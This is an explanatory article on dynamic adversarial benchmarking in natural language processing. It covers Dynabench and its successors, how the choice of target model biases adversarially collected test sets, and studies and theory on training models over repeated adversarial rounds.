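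Workers reported 43.71% of the 75,669 questions as model errors, and verifiers confirmed 37.69% of the total. The average confirmed error took a little over five tries and nearly four minutes. Verifiers upheld 86% of the workers' reports, compared with about half in Adversarial NLI, but the two figures come from different tasks and different checks. Verifiers of the picture questions saw the model's answer and judged whether it was correct, while the NLI verifiers had to choose a label themselves, which leaves more room for disagreement.

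The 28,522 confirmed errors became a test on which people scored 91 and none of the models scored above 34. Three leading models correctly answered an ordinary question about one photo, "How many cats are in the image?" An adversarial question about another photo asked how many cartoon drawings were on a cat's tie, and the models answered one, one and two instead of four. A model that can read text inside pictures scored best, since many workers had asked about brand names and signs. Most of the others did no better than a program that always gave the most common answer for each type of question, such as "no" for yes-or-no questions.

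The target model scored 10, while a copy trained with a different random seed scored 27, about the same as competing models. Some of the questions therefore exploited quirks of the target, but most of the difficulty was common to the image models of 2021.

### Answers to the obvious objections

Kiela and colleagues accepted that the method was expensive, citing estimates from the datasets' creators that an Adversarial NLI example cost up to twice as much as one in the older NLI sets. They defended the expense as a bet that an adversarial benchmark would last longer and that each example would be worth more to researchers. The cost per example also leaves out some infrastructure. Vidgen and colleagues write that their project would have been impossible without a website and servers that could run a good model with little delay.

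The founders thought the main obstacle to adoption was that scores lose their meaning when the test keeps changing. They pointed to machine translation, where an annual workshop issues new test data and nobody expects a score from 2016 to be comparable to one from 2014. They also recommended testing new models on every past round and on good fixed test sets, perhaps with more weight on recent rounds. They argued that a software company doesn't throw away its old tests when it writes new ones. New models can be tested on all the rounds so far, but an old model has no score on later rounds unless someone can still run it.

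Models that write free text raised a different problem. The platform had to decide within moments whether a model was wrong, which is easy if the answer is a label or a few highlighted words, but an essay or a summary has no single correct version to compare it with. Kiela and colleagues suggested turning such tasks into multiple-choice questions with tempting wrong options, or asking the annotator whether the model's text was good enough. They considered both feasible but said they needed further research. The second option, which is close to what Sheng and colleagues did with pictures, relies on the judgment of the person trying to make the model fail, so independent verification becomes more important.

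### From fooling models to hosting leaderboards

*Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) addressed the problem of old models by having researchers upload the model itself, where many other leaderboards accepted a file of its answers or a self-reported score. Dynabench could then run any uploaded model on new data, and the best models could become targets for writers. Uploading a simple model took about ten lines of code. Because the same copy ran on every dataset, researchers couldn't pick a different version for each test.

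Dynaboard also measured speed, memory use, fairness and robustness to small changes such as typing errors. It combined these with accuracy into a "Dynascore", in which accuracy had half the weight by default, though users could change the weights. To measure fairness, the software replaced "he" with "they", or a name such as James with Jamal, and counted how often the prediction stayed the same. Ma and colleagues admitted that this was crude but preferred it to having no measure. Its crudeness is clear from a published leaderboard for question answering, where a dummy program that always returned the entire passage had the highest fairness score of the ten entries, 95.97. The program had an accuracy score of 5.99 and came last on the Dynascore.

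Adding a task to the platform still took months of programming. *Dynatask* (Thrush, Tirumala and colleagues, 2022) reduced this to writing a short settings file that lists what people enter, what the model returns and how to score it. The software builds the web pages for writers and verifiers from that file. By then, Dynabench had 24 tasks, including private ones, and 5,595 crowdworkers had contributed to its 559,229 examples. Adversarial NLI, most of which predates the platform, probably makes up almost a third of these.

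Facebook had promised to fund annotators for the first four tasks, but Thrush and colleagues required new task owners to find and pay their own. Owners could also run their own servers, so that no single organization had to pay for every model.

Some of the new tasks did not involve writing adversarial examples. The organizers of a translation contest covering more than 10,000 language pairs used Dynabench only to receive and score models. Participants in DataPerf, a project on measuring dataset quality, uploaded training data, which the platform automatically used to train and test models.

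Question writers got their own contest in July 2022, at *The First Workshop on Dynamic Adversarial Data Collection* (2022). *longhorns at DADC 2022* (2022) reports that each team submitted 100 questions about short passages, and the team with the highest validated error rate won. Kiela and colleagues had proposed this rate as a measure of models, but the contest used it to rank the question writers. The *longhorns* team was made up of linguists, the kind of writers the founders had expected to need.

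By this time, Kiela and Thrush had left Facebook for Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. In his talk *Rethinking Benchmarking in AI*, Kiela (2022) listed 13 papers from the Dynabench team and announced a partnership with MLCommons, an industry consortium best known for its tests of computer hardware. In the summer of 2022, MLCommons formed a working group to develop the platform, which then had about 1,800 registered users. Kiela and colleagues' code repository now directs visitors to the consortium's version.

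Under MLCommons, leaderboards became more prominent. Google Research's *Data-centric ML benchmarking*, which announced DataPerf's 2023 challenges, describes Dynabench as a project for "data-centric leaderboards". MLCommons later merged the Dynabench and DataPerf groups but kept adversarial collection as one of the new group's aims. As of July 2025, MLCommons' *Data-centric ML* still listed plans to add three tasks a year (one of them a major task such as safety), improve the platform for experiments with large language models, and find a "sustainable funding model".

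There is no public sign that those plans went ahead. The headlines MLCommons featured between June and November 2025 covered subjects such as jailbreaks, AI agents and data storage, but not Dynabench. In July 2026, Meta AI still had a page inviting visitors to create examples, but no new data round or software release is known from 2025 or 2026. Adversarial collection on Dynabench appears to have stopped, although nobody has announced that the platform is closing.

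## How the choice of target model shapes the questions

A test made up of one model's errors is harder for some models than for others. Suppose models A and B each answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, and researchers keep only the 200 that A got wrong. A scores 0% on those 200, and B's score depends on how many of A's errors it shares. If their errors are independent, B fails on a fifth of the 200 and scores 80%. If B shares half of A's errors, it scores 50%. The models were equally good on the full set, so the gap on the new one comes entirely from choosing A as the target.

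The selection can also rank a worse model above a better one. A model C that answers only 600 of the 1,000 questions correctly, with errors independent of A's, scores 60% on the 200 questions. B scores 50% if it shares half of A's errors, even though B is a much better model than C.

### How many errors models share

In Adversarial NLI, each round was harder for the type of model it targeted. Nie and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa on the same non-adversarial data (SNLI and MultiNLI), and RoBERTa did better on both of those benchmarks. On round 1, which targeted BERT, RoBERTa scored 47.6% and BERT scored 0%. On rounds 2 and 3, which targeted RoBERTa models, BERT scored higher, by 28.9% to 25.4% and 28.8% to 22.1%.

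Those last four scores are all worse than guessing, so they hardly show that BERT was more skilled. XLNet, a third design that was never a target, gives a fairer comparison. After training on all the data, it scored lower than RoBERTa on SNLI, MultiNLI and round 1, but higher on round 2 (50.7 to 48.9) and round 3 (48.3 to 44.4). The round 2 lead could easily be chance on a test of 1,000 items, but the round 3 lead is less likely to be.

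Today's language models are unlikely to make independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they picked among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Wrong answer keys may explain part of this agreement, since two models that both give the true answer to a miskeyed question are counted as making the same error.

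Kim and colleagues' figure is how often two models agree when both are wrong, not the share of A's errors that B also makes. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) comes closer to that share by measuring how often two models give the same wrong answer, out of all cases in which at least one is wrong. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, this rate ranged from 2.1% to 46.5% across four pairs of models. If the two models in the highest-rate pair were equally accurate, they would share at least 63% of their errors, so each would score at most 37% on a test built from the other's errors. A model from the lowest-rate pair could score far higher on a test built from its partner's errors. The size of the selection effect therefore depends heavily on which two models are compared.

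### One collection, three targets

In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) ran the same collection three times with different target models, which makes the target's effect easier to see. The targets were BiDAF (a reading model that predates BERT), BERT and RoBERTa. All three were trained on SQuAD, and the writers worked with the same kind of Wikipedia passages. As on Dynabench later, a question succeeded if the model's answer shared too few words with the writer's.

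The team collected 12,000 successful questions against each target, with 10,000 for training and 1,000 each for development and testing. The whole project cost about $27,000. Three other people tried to answer each development and test question, and the team kept the question only if at least one gave a matching answer. In the table, F1 measures word overlap with the recorded answer.

| Target model | Its F1 on SQuAD | Writers' success rate | Answerable questions | Human F1 on the test set |
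|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 77.5 | 59.4% | 87.95% | 78.5 |
| BERT | 90.3 | 47.1% | 85.41% | 76.9 |
| RoBERTa | 93.6 | 44.0% | 82.63% | 73.7 |

A stronger target made the questions harder for people as well as for models. Bartolo and colleagues warn that bad questions are difficult to separate from hard ones, and that their check probably threw out some valid questions. But the rates fit the argument that checking matters more as models improve. At those rates, writers produced seven or eight unanswerable questions that beat the model per 100 attempts, whichever model it was, while the number of answerable ones that did so fell from 52 against BiDAF to 40 against BERT and 36 against RoBERTa.

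The team also tested whether the questions exploited quirks of one copy of a model. They retrained each target ten times on the same data, changing only the random seed, which sets the model's starting weights and the order in which it sees the examples. The original BERT had no exact matches on its own test set, because the set included only questions that it had failed. The retrained copies averaged 18.9% for BERT, 16.1% for RoBERTa and 11.6% for BiDAF. People matched the recorded answer exactly on only about 60% of the questions, so 18.9% is sizable for a model that differs from the target only by chance. But the retrained copies still failed most of the questions, so writers had mainly found weaknesses shared by models of the same type.

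All three types shared many of those weaknesses. After training on the 10,000 questions written against BiDAF, RoBERTa scored 39.9 F1 on the test set written against RoBERTa. Training on the questions written against RoBERTa gave 41.0, while training on 10,000 ordinary SQuAD questions gave 22.1. Questions written against a model that is several years out of date can evidently still be useful for training a newer one.

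Some weaknesses did belong to one type of model. When Bartolo and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa on SQuAD and all three new datasets together, each model scored lower than the other on the test set built against it. They suggest that each kind of model may have its own weaknesses. The evidence is stronger for RoBERTa than for BERT. RoBERTa led by 3.1 points on the BiDAF set, where neither model was the target, and by 2.9 on the BERT set, so being the target doesn't seem to have put BERT at any extra disadvantage after this training. On the RoBERTa set, BERT led by 1.5 points.

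### Different without being better

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, agreed with the Dynabench team that the standard benchmarks had stopped working. But they argued that collecting examples on which current models fail is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark, and named Dynabench as the leading example of this approach.

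Bowman and Dahl's first worry is about incentives. A new model can top an adversarial leaderboard by making fewer errors than the target or just different ones, because the questions that would expose the new errors aren't in the test. In the example above, a developer who cuts the share of A's errors that B repeats from a half to a fifth raises B's score from 50% to 80% without making B more accurate on the full set of questions. They suggest that someone could do this on purpose by training a model only on text that the target never saw. They don't report that anyone has, but researchers could also do it by accident and report progress they haven't made.

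The second worry is coverage. A good reading test should cover every skill that reading requires, including those the target already handles well. Selecting for the target's errors removes the questions that test those skills, so a later model could lose one of them without losing many points. At the extreme, a test could consist entirely of one model's errors, and Bowman and Dahl point out that anyone can build such a test for any model that isn't perfect.

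*Beat the AI* offers some evidence of this. Bartolo and colleagues tagged 100 questions from each set by the kind of reasoning they needed. Eleven of the questions aimed at BiDAF required a comparison, as did one of those aimed at BERT and three of those aimed at RoBERTa. BiDAF seems to have been especially bad at comparisons. On DROP, a benchmark in which about 60% of the questions involve comparison, it scored 8.6 F1, while BERT scored 28.9 and RoBERTa 39.4. Writers seem to have asked fewer comparison questions when those questions were less likely to fool the model, even though RoBERTa was still far from mastering them.

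The samples are small, but this is better evidence than the decline in numerical questions that Williams and colleagues found in Adversarial NLI, because *Beat the AI* used the same kind of text throughout.

However, the coverage of adversarial data has to be compared with that of ordinary crowdsourced data, which can be very narrow. The passage stated the answer almost word for word for 57% of the tagged questions in SQuAD, but for only 8% of those in the set aimed at BiDAF. Questions in all three adversarial sets involved more paraphrasing and required more outside knowledge, and some were about space and time, which SQuAD questions almost never are. Bowman and Dahl class Dynabench as a kind of filtering, but filtering can only remove questions from an existing collection, while a person whose comparison questions keep failing to fool the model can think of another kind. The objection about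 coverage therefore applies to both filtering and live writing, but it is stronger against filtering.

Bowman and Dahl wanted researchers to keep testing models on ordinary data, but to make that data harder, larger and better labeled. They admitted this would be expensive. Detecting an improvement in accuracy from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many questions as detecting one from 80% to 81%. They estimated that 500,000 simple examples with ten labels each would cost more than $1 million at $15 an hour.

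They did think occasional adversarial competitions could be useful alongside an ordinary benchmark. Organizers would compare how hard it is to collect valid errors from each of several systems, using the question writers' success rate as the measure. Each system would face questions written against it, which avoids the selection effect of one system benefiting from a test made of another's errors, but requires new human work for every system.

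### Eighteen models as filters

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen, Bowman and colleagues (2021) tested how much the choice of model matters. Paying people to write a new dataset against each of many models would be very expensive, so most of their experiments filtered existing data. They used 18 models of varying strength and the development sets of SNLI, MultiNLI and two multiple-choice commonsense benchmarks.

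The filter was an adapted version of AFLite. One of the 18 models first converts each question into a list of numbers representing its content. AFLite trains many simple classifiers on these lists, using random portions of the training questions, and removes every test question that a large enough share of the classifiers gets right. It repeats this until a pass removes few questions, and the remaining questions form the hard test. Phang and colleagues then scored all 18 models on this test, and repeated the process using each of the other models to convert the questions.

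Stronger filters made the tests harder for nearly all the models. On the full MultiNLI set, most models scored between 80% and 90%, but after filtering with the strongest model, a version of DeBERTa, none scored above 45%. The ranking of the models also changed from one filter to the next, especially on the two NLI datasets. Some of that change is noise, as Phang and colleagues acknowledge. When 18 models score between 35% and 45%, a few questions can move a model several places in the ranking.

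Almost every model fell several places in the ranking when it was tested on data filtered by a copy of itself. The exceptions were the weakest models, which had little or no room to fall. No model rose, so noise can't explain the pattern. The two copies were fine-tuned separately and shared only the pretrained model they started from. If a company releases several models with the same base, all of them could therefore be penalized when a benchmark's makers use one as the target.

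Filtering also tended to keep questions that people disagreed about. Each SNLI and MultiNLI question in the experiment had labels from five people, and agreement on the remaining questions fell almost steadily as the filter got stronger. People agreed very often on the questions that AFLite removed in its first pass. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the disputed questions were difficult, ambiguous or mislabeled, but a ranking that depends on them is hard to trust in each case. They suggest collecting more labels for such questions and asking models to predict how people's answers will split, since a single official label hides the disagreement.

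They had less evidence on human-written adversarial data. They tested the same range of models on Adversarial NLI and the *Beat the AI* questions. Both datasets were harder for all the models, and RoBERTa scored markedly below chance on the two NLI rounds built against it, while most other models scored near chance. But only two of the tested models had been targets, so the team drew no firm conclusion about live writing. They advised researchers to test a wide range of models and not to measure a dataset's difficulty with the model that helped build it.

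### Several targets, and ordinary questions too

Kiela and colleagues anticipated that the data might depend too heavily on the target model, and proposed using many models of different designs, with several random seeds each. Adversarial NLI's later rounds had already used several separately trained copies of RoBERTa. The retraining test in *Beat the AI* suggests that using copies would reduce the dependence that comes from chance in training, but would not address the weaknesses common to all RoBERTa models.

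Adding a second target model treats the targets more equally, but models outside the group still have an advantage. Suppose A and B from the first example, which share half their errors, are each the target for half of the questions. Each scores 0% on the half built against it and 50% on the other half, so they tie at 25%, as equally good models should. But a third model that is just as good, and whose errors are independent of theirs, scores 80%. Requiring each question to fool both A and B lowers both to 0% and widens their gap with the third model. A larger and more varied group of targets helps to the extent that models outside the group resemble those in it.

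Kiela and colleagues answered the question of how to account for models that don't exist yet with "Obviously, we can't". They thought a group of good models would be a reasonable approximation to future ones, but did not guarantee it.

Their other two proposals better address Bowman and Dahl's objections. One was to keep using past rounds and fixed test sets. In the worked example, a researcher who also reports scores on all 1,000 questions will see that A and B are tied at 80%. Testing on every round helps most when the rounds have different targets, as in Adversarial NLI, where round 1 favored RoBERTa and the later rounds favored BERT. If every target descends from the same model, averaging the rounds repeats the same bias.

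The other proposal was to combine adversarial questions with ordinary ones, preferably from real use, to measure both average and worst-case performance. The ordinary questions cover skills that adversarial selection removes from the test, and they make the result less dependent on the target model. But if researchers report only the combined score, good performance on the ordinary questions can hide failures on the adversarial ones.

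*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) shows how large the effect can be even with five target models. The three researchers, who work at the commercial data firm RWS TrainAI, tested whether models can spot grammatical errors in 30 languages. For each language, three professional linguists wrote sentences, half with an error and half without. A sentence qualified only if it fooled at least two of five models, one each from Google, OpenAI, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek. The team deliberately left out the companies' flagship models so that the test wouldn't be unfairly hard for the models at the top of the leaderboard. The other two linguists then checked each sentence without knowing which models it had fooled, and about 83% passed.

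Burkert and colleagues measured the selection effect by rescoring all the models, for each company in turn, on the sentences that qualified without relying on that company's model. Relative to the other models, Meta's gained 0.11, DeepSeek's and xAI's 0.07 each, and Google's 0.02, while OpenAI's lost 0.01. The scale runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for guessing, and the best model on the full test scored only 0.36, so a gain of 0.11 is large. Two newer xAI models also scored lower because an older relative was one of the five, which matches the penalty that Phang and colleagues found for models with a common base. The leading models on the grammar test came from Google and OpenAI, where the effect was negligible, so the top of the ranking appears sound, but the comparison between Meta and the others is less reliable.

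### Hard for models, easy for people

A more direct approach is to ask people the same questions. A question that fools one model may be hard for everyone, badly written, or difficult only for that model. In *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024) proposed AdvScore, a measure that is high when capable people tend to answer a question correctly and capable models don't.

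AdvScore uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the skill of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question at the same time. Here the test-takers are both people and models. The probability that a test-taker answers a question correctly is

σ(*γ*(*β* − *θ*)),

where *β* is the test-taker's skill, *θ* is the question's difficulty, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. A test-taker whose skill equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. The third quantity, *γ*, describes how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. "What is a capital of Georgia?" has a *γ* near zero if the key lists only one of Atlanta and Tbilisi, because skill doesn't help anyone to guess which Georgia the writer meant.

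For each question, Sung and colleagues calculate the probability of a correct answer for a typical above-average person and subtract the probability for a typical above-average model. The difference is the margin, *μ*. They reduce it if the most skilled people differ in their chances of answering correctly (*δ*), and increase it if the question separates strong from weak test-takers (*κ*, which rises from 0 towards 1 as *γ* grows):

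AdvScore = *μ* / (1 + *δ*) × (1 + *κ*).

The score for a dataset is the average over its questions, and a negative score means the questions are easier for models than for people. Disagreement lowers a question's score by at most a third, since *δ* can't exceed 0.5. Most of the protection against ambiguous questions comes from the margin, because people and models have roughly the same chance of answering correctly when *γ* is near zero.

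Sung and colleagues compared four datasets, using ten models released up to 2024. TrickMe contains trivia questions that people wrote against a model, FM2 has true and false claims from an online game, and Bamboogle has questions that need two steps, such as naming the capital of the second-largest US state by area. They built the fourth, AdvQA, themselves. Trivia writers competed to write questions with live feedback from several models. They produced 399, and 182 remained after editors and players removed the weak ones.

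| Dataset | AdvScore | Margin (*μ*) | Disagreement (*δ*) | Discrimination (*κ*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQA | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| TrickMe | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| FM2 | −0.07 | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Bamboogle | −0.21 | −0.12 | 0.11 | 0.93 |

Two of the four datasets were no longer adversarial in this sense, although their makers designed them to be hard for models. When Sung and colleagues repeated the calculation with only the models available in each year, TrickMe had the highest score in 2020 and then fell sharply, while the scores for FM2 and Bamboogle were negative from 2022 onward. AdvQA's score fell the least. Its writers worked mostly against models older and weaker than those in the comparison, so the selection effect probably accounts for little of its margin.

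AdvQA's lead is less impressive than it looks, however. The team that designed the measure also built AdvQA, and gave prizes to the writers whose questions scored highest on it. The human answerers also differed between datasets. Teams of trivia experts and crowdworkers answered AdvQA's questions, but only crowdworkers answered Bamboogle's. On a Bamboogle question about who directed the highest-grossing film, GPT-4 correctly answered James Cameron, while the human response that Sung and colleagues quote is "No idea". A negative score can therefore mean that models know more facts than the particular people who answered, even if they reason no better.

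AdvScore also requires many human answers to each dataset, preferably including some from experts, which Sung and colleagues list as a limitation. A group of models can estimate how hard a question is for other models, but the score also depends on how hard the question is for people.

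## What repeated rounds do to models trained on the data

Bowman and Dahl's objections concern the use of adversarial questions to test models. The method is also meant to produce better training data. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of research on how models change the data they later encounter, describes the hope that models will improve steadily by learning from their mistakes.

Adversarial NLI gave this hope some support, since training on a round's data greatly raised scores on that round's test set. But Nie and colleagues had no comparison group of workers writing hypotheses about the same passages without a model, so they could not tell how much hypotheses written that way would have helped.

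### One round, compared with no model

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues made that comparison in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (2021). They randomly assigned workers to write questions that would fool a BERT model, questions that would fool ELECTRA (a later model that scored slightly higher), or ordinary questions with no model present. All three groups worked from the same 10,000 passages, each the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article, and wrote five questions per passage. Everyone earned 75 cents per passage, and workers who faced a model got another 15 cents for each question that fooled it, so they could double their pay. The study involved 741 question writers, took seven months and cost about $50,000.

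Adversarial data can differ from ordinary data because people write differently when they are trying to fool a model, and because researchers then keep only the questions that fooled it. To separate these effects, Kaushik and colleagues built matched training sets. For example, if two of a passage's five questions fooled BERT, the "fooled" set got those two, the "random" set got two picked at random from the same five, and the "ordinary" set got two questions about that passage by annotators who worked without a model. Each of these sets had about 11,300 training questions.

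The team trained several models on each set and tested them on the three *Beat the AI* datasets and on 12 others from a 2019 reading-comprehension competition. The subjects of those 12 include news, trivia, biomedical articles and school textbooks. The table shows the average percentage of answers that exactly matched the recorded one.

| Training set | BERT, adversarial tests | BERT, 12 other tests | RoBERTa, adversarial tests | RoBERTa, 12 other tests |
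|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooled | 16.9 | 23.4 | 32.8 | 38.0 |
| Random | 19.5 | 30.2 | 33.5 | 42.6 |
| Ordinary | 17.7 | 33.2 | 24.3 | 43.9 |

Compared with training on ordinary questions, training on questions that fooled BERT raised RoBERTa's average on the adversarial tests by more than eight points but lowered it on the other tests by about six. BERT gained nothing on the adversarial tests and lost even more than RoBERTa on the others. It did significantly better on nine of the 12 other datasets after training on ordinary questions than on the fooled set, by more than ten points on six of them. DROP was an exception, with RoBERTa scoring 34.1 after training on the fooled set and 24.4 after training on ordinary questions, but DROP's question writers also had to beat a model.

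Researchers usually add adversarial data to their existing data. When Kaushik and colleagues added each set to 23,100 existing questions, every set improved BERT's results on the 12 other tests, but the fooled set helped least. RoBERTa averaged 46.6 on those tests when trained on the existing questions alone. Adding the fooled set lowered its average to 42.2, while the random set raised it to 47.0 and the ordinary set to 47.7.

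Most of the harm therefore came from keeping only the successes. BERT scored ten points lower on the other tests when trained on the fooled set than when trained on the ordinary set, but only about three points lower when trained on the random set. The random set was also at least as good as the fooled set on the adversarial tests. It seems, then, that researchers who have paid for adversarial writing should train on the failed attempts too. This does not necessarily conflict with Adversarial NLI, where confirmed errors were much better training data than unverified examples, because those unverified examples included none that had fooled the model, whereas the random set is a mixture.

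Wrong answer keys may explain part of the harm. Other workers checked only about a fifth of the questions, and the team discarded a writer's work only if at least 20% of the checked questions were faulty. Selecting questions that the model got wrong raises the share with wrong keys, so that share is probably higher in the fooled set than in the random set. Kaushik and colleagues didn't measure this, so nobody knows how much of the difference between the two sets comes from wrong keys.

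The fooled questions also covered a narrower range. Each development set had 1,130 questions, of which 148 began with "when" in the ordinary set, 103 in the random set and 50 in the fooled set. BERT was probably good at finding dates, so the writers asked about them less often, and keeping only the questions that fooled it then removed many of the date questions they did write. This is the loss of coverage that Bowman and Dahl warned about, and it affected training as well as testing. Kaushik and colleagues suggest giving writers existing questions to edit, as Potts and colleagues did with Yelp sentences.

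### Twenty rounds on ten passages

Kaushik and colleagues collected only one round, against models that never changed. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, suspected that this was too few, because one round covers the weaknesses of one model. If researchers retrain the model after every round, its weaknesses change, and examples written to target the new ones might eventually cover most of what the task requires.

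Twenty rounds at the scale of Adversarial NLI would have taken years, so the team shrank the task. All the hypotheses concerned ten paragraphs from old books, on subjects ranging from the physics of sound to a crooked baseball owner, and the only labels were "entailed" and "not entailed". Three separate groups of workers each wrote 550 hypotheses per round:

- One group had no model.
- One faced a fixed RoBERTa model, trained on SNLI, MultiNLI and FEVER.
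- One started with the same RoBERTa model, but the team trained it further after each round on everything the group had written so far.

The groups worked in parallel, and each round took about a day. Three other workers labeled each hypothesis without seeing the writer's label. If they disagreed, two more labeled it, and the team kept it only if four of the five agreed. The team kept between 6,911 and 7,684 of each group's 11,000 hypotheses. It trained on all of those, whether or not they had fooled a model, so the data resemble Kaushik and colleagues' random set more than their fooled set.

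One paragraph says that Michael Faraday's father was the third of ten children and married Margaret Hastwell. In the last round, a worker without a model wrote that Faraday's mother was named Margaret, which takes little more than reading the sentence. A worker writing against the updated model wrote "Michael had at least nine uncles and/or aunts", which requires counting the father's siblings, and the model got it wrong.

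For the test set, three of the researchers and five other NLI specialists wrote 1,000 hypotheses about the same paragraphs without a model, trying to cover many kinds of reasoning. The team removed 21 items that too many crowdworkers got wrong. Individual workers answered the rest correctly 93.2% of the time.

Ordinary data gave the best results for the first four rounds. Accuracy from ordinary data then leveled off, while adversarial data continued to help. After 20 rounds, a RoBERTa model trained on data from the updated-model group scored 84.4%. It made 26% fewer errors than one trained on ordinary data, which implies that the model trained on ordinary data scored about 79%. Data from the fixed-model group gave a result in between, and all three differences were statistically significant. Researchers who stopped after one round would have concluded, as Kaushik and colleagues did, that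 ordinary data were better for a non-adversarial test.

Each adversarial example cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, so a fair comparison would set ten adversarial rounds against 20 ordinary rounds. Wallace and colleagues argue that the adversarial examples were still better value, because ordinary data had nearly stopped helping. That holds only for a project large enough to reach that point. Four rounds produced about 220 hypotheses per paragraph before checking, whereas an SNLI worker wrote three for each caption. A dataset that spreads a limited budget over thousands of passages may stay in the range where ordinary data are better.

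### More varied data, with slightly fewer shortcuts

Wallace and colleagues compared samples of 6,911 hypotheses from each group and found that the adversarially written ones were, if anything, more varied. Bowman and Dahl had feared that adversarial writing would make the data less varied.

| Measure | No model | Fixed model | Updated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different words | 4,000 | 4,200 | 4,300 |
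| Different pairs of adjacent words | 23,300 | 24,800 | 25,600 |
| Average similarity to the closest other hypothesis | 41.2 | 41.9 | 39.5 |
| Average length in words | 10.1 | 10.9 | 12.1 |
| Reading level (higher is harder) | 4.9 | 5.4 | 5.9 |
| Accuracy of a model that sees only the hypothesis | 75.4% | 69.3% | 69.7% |
| Entailments among hypotheses that mostly repeat the passage's words | 54.2% | 49.2% | 47.3% |

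The last two rows measure annotation artifacts, so lower is better. Sentence structure also became steadily more complex over the rounds in the updated-model group, but stayed about the same in the other two groups. This is good evidence that retraining the target model changes what people write.

Some of the differences are smaller than they look. The larger vocabulary partly reflects the longer hypotheses. The groups also had different proportions of the two labels. Always choosing the more common label would score 58.5% on the ordinary data, 56.3% on the fixed-model data and 54.6% on the updated-model data. The hypothesis-only model scored about 17, 13 and 15 points above those baselines, so the updated-model data had only slightly less wording that gave away the label than the ordinary data.

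The test was also narrow because it covered only ten paragraphs. The specialists' items were new, but every model had already trained on hundreds of hypotheses about the same paragraphs. Wallace and colleagues also tested their final models on MultiNLI and on HANS, a set designed to catch models that rely on word overlap. All three scored about the same as the starting model. After twenty rounds, RoBERTa had learned a great deal about the ten paragraphs but was not noticeably better at inference elsewhere. The two studies therefore agree more than their headline results suggest, because neither found that adversarial training data helped on ordinary tests about unfamiliar text.

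The advantage carried over to another model, but it shrank. ALBERT, a newer model that none of the writers had faced, scored 83.1% after training on the ordinary data, 84.6% with the fixed-model data and 85.8% with the updated-model data. ALBERT made about 16% fewer errors with the updated-model data than with the ordinary data, compared with 26% fewer for RoBERTa. Wallace and colleagues tested only one task and stopped at 20 rounds because scores on their validation data were leveling off. At that point, the best RoBERTa model still scored almost nine points below people.

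### How progress can stall

Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, studied mathematically whether models keep improving as the rounds continue. Let *D* be the distribution of all the questions that matter, *f* the rule that gives each its correct label, and *D*₀ the ordinary data at the start. In round *t*:

1. Researchers train a classifier *h*ₜ on the current data *D*ₜ. It may be wrong on a share of up to *ε* of those data.
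2. Writers find every kind of question that *h*ₜ gets wrong. Their examples follow *D* restricted to the questions where *h*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x*).
3. Researchers mix the starting data with the errors from every round so far, and the mixture becomes *D*ₜ₊₁.

At the end, all the classifiers vote on each question, and success is measured by how often the majority is wrong on *D*. Training once on ordinary data already gives an error of at most *ε*, so the rounds are worthwhile only if they bring the error well below *ε*.

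With perfect training (*ε* = 0), three rounds are enough to make the majority vote of the three classifiers always correct. Each new classifier correctly answers every question the earlier ones missed, so no two classifiers miss the same question.

Three rounds still help when training is imperfect. Suppose the starting data match *D*, every mixture has equal parts, and each classifier is wrong on at most *ε* of its training data. The second dataset is half starting data and half *h*₀'s errors, so *h*₁ can be wrong on at most 2*ε* of each half. Since *h*₀ is wrong on at most *ε* of *D*, both classifiers are wrong on at most 2*ε* × *ε* = 2*ε*² of *D*. The third dataset adds *h*₁'s errors as a third part, so *h*₂ can be wrong on at most 3*ε* of each part. It therefore shares errors with *h*₀ on at most 3*ε* × *ε* = 3*ε*² of *D*, and with *h*₁ on at most 3*ε* × 2*ε* = 6*ε*². The majority vote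 is wrong only where at least two classifiers are, so its error is at most 2*ε*² + 3*ε*² + 6*ε*² = 11*ε*², or 2.75% if *ε* is 5%.

But Shirali and colleagues also proved that no number of further rounds can guarantee an error below *ε*²/8, however the researchers weight the data or the votes. The proof builds a case in which all the classifiers share a small set of errors that they never have to correct. For example, suppose *ε* is 10% and *D* consists of 800 equally likely questions. Each classifier gets 20 wrong: one that every classifier misses, and 19 that no other classifier misses. The writers report the shared question every time, but it makes up only a twentieth of each batch of errors. A new classifier that misses it is wrong on 5% of each earlier batch and 2.5% of the ordinary data, well within the 10% it is allowed. No classifier has to learn that question, so the majority always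 gets it wrong, and its error stays at one in 800, which is exactly *ε*²/8. After 20 rounds the proof reuses earlier classifiers, which the 10% limit still allows, so the process can go on forever without progress.

Mislabeled data make matters worse. Suppose that 10% of questions have random labels and that a model's errors on the other questions make up only 1% of *D*. The model will disagree with half of the random labels, so they account for five-sixths of its apparent errors. After one round of equal mixing, about 47% of the new dataset has random labels, up from 10%. Shirali and colleagues prove that such questions can remain a large share of the data for many rounds. Verification has to solve this problem, which does added harm here because the next model trains on the result.

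### A design that does better, at a price

Shirali and colleagues also analyzed a hierarchical design, in which researchers run three rounds and combine the resulting classifiers into one by majority vote. Writers then look for errors in the combined classifier, and researchers add these to the starting data for another three rounds. After a third set of three rounds, a vote among the three combined classifiers determines the final prediction.

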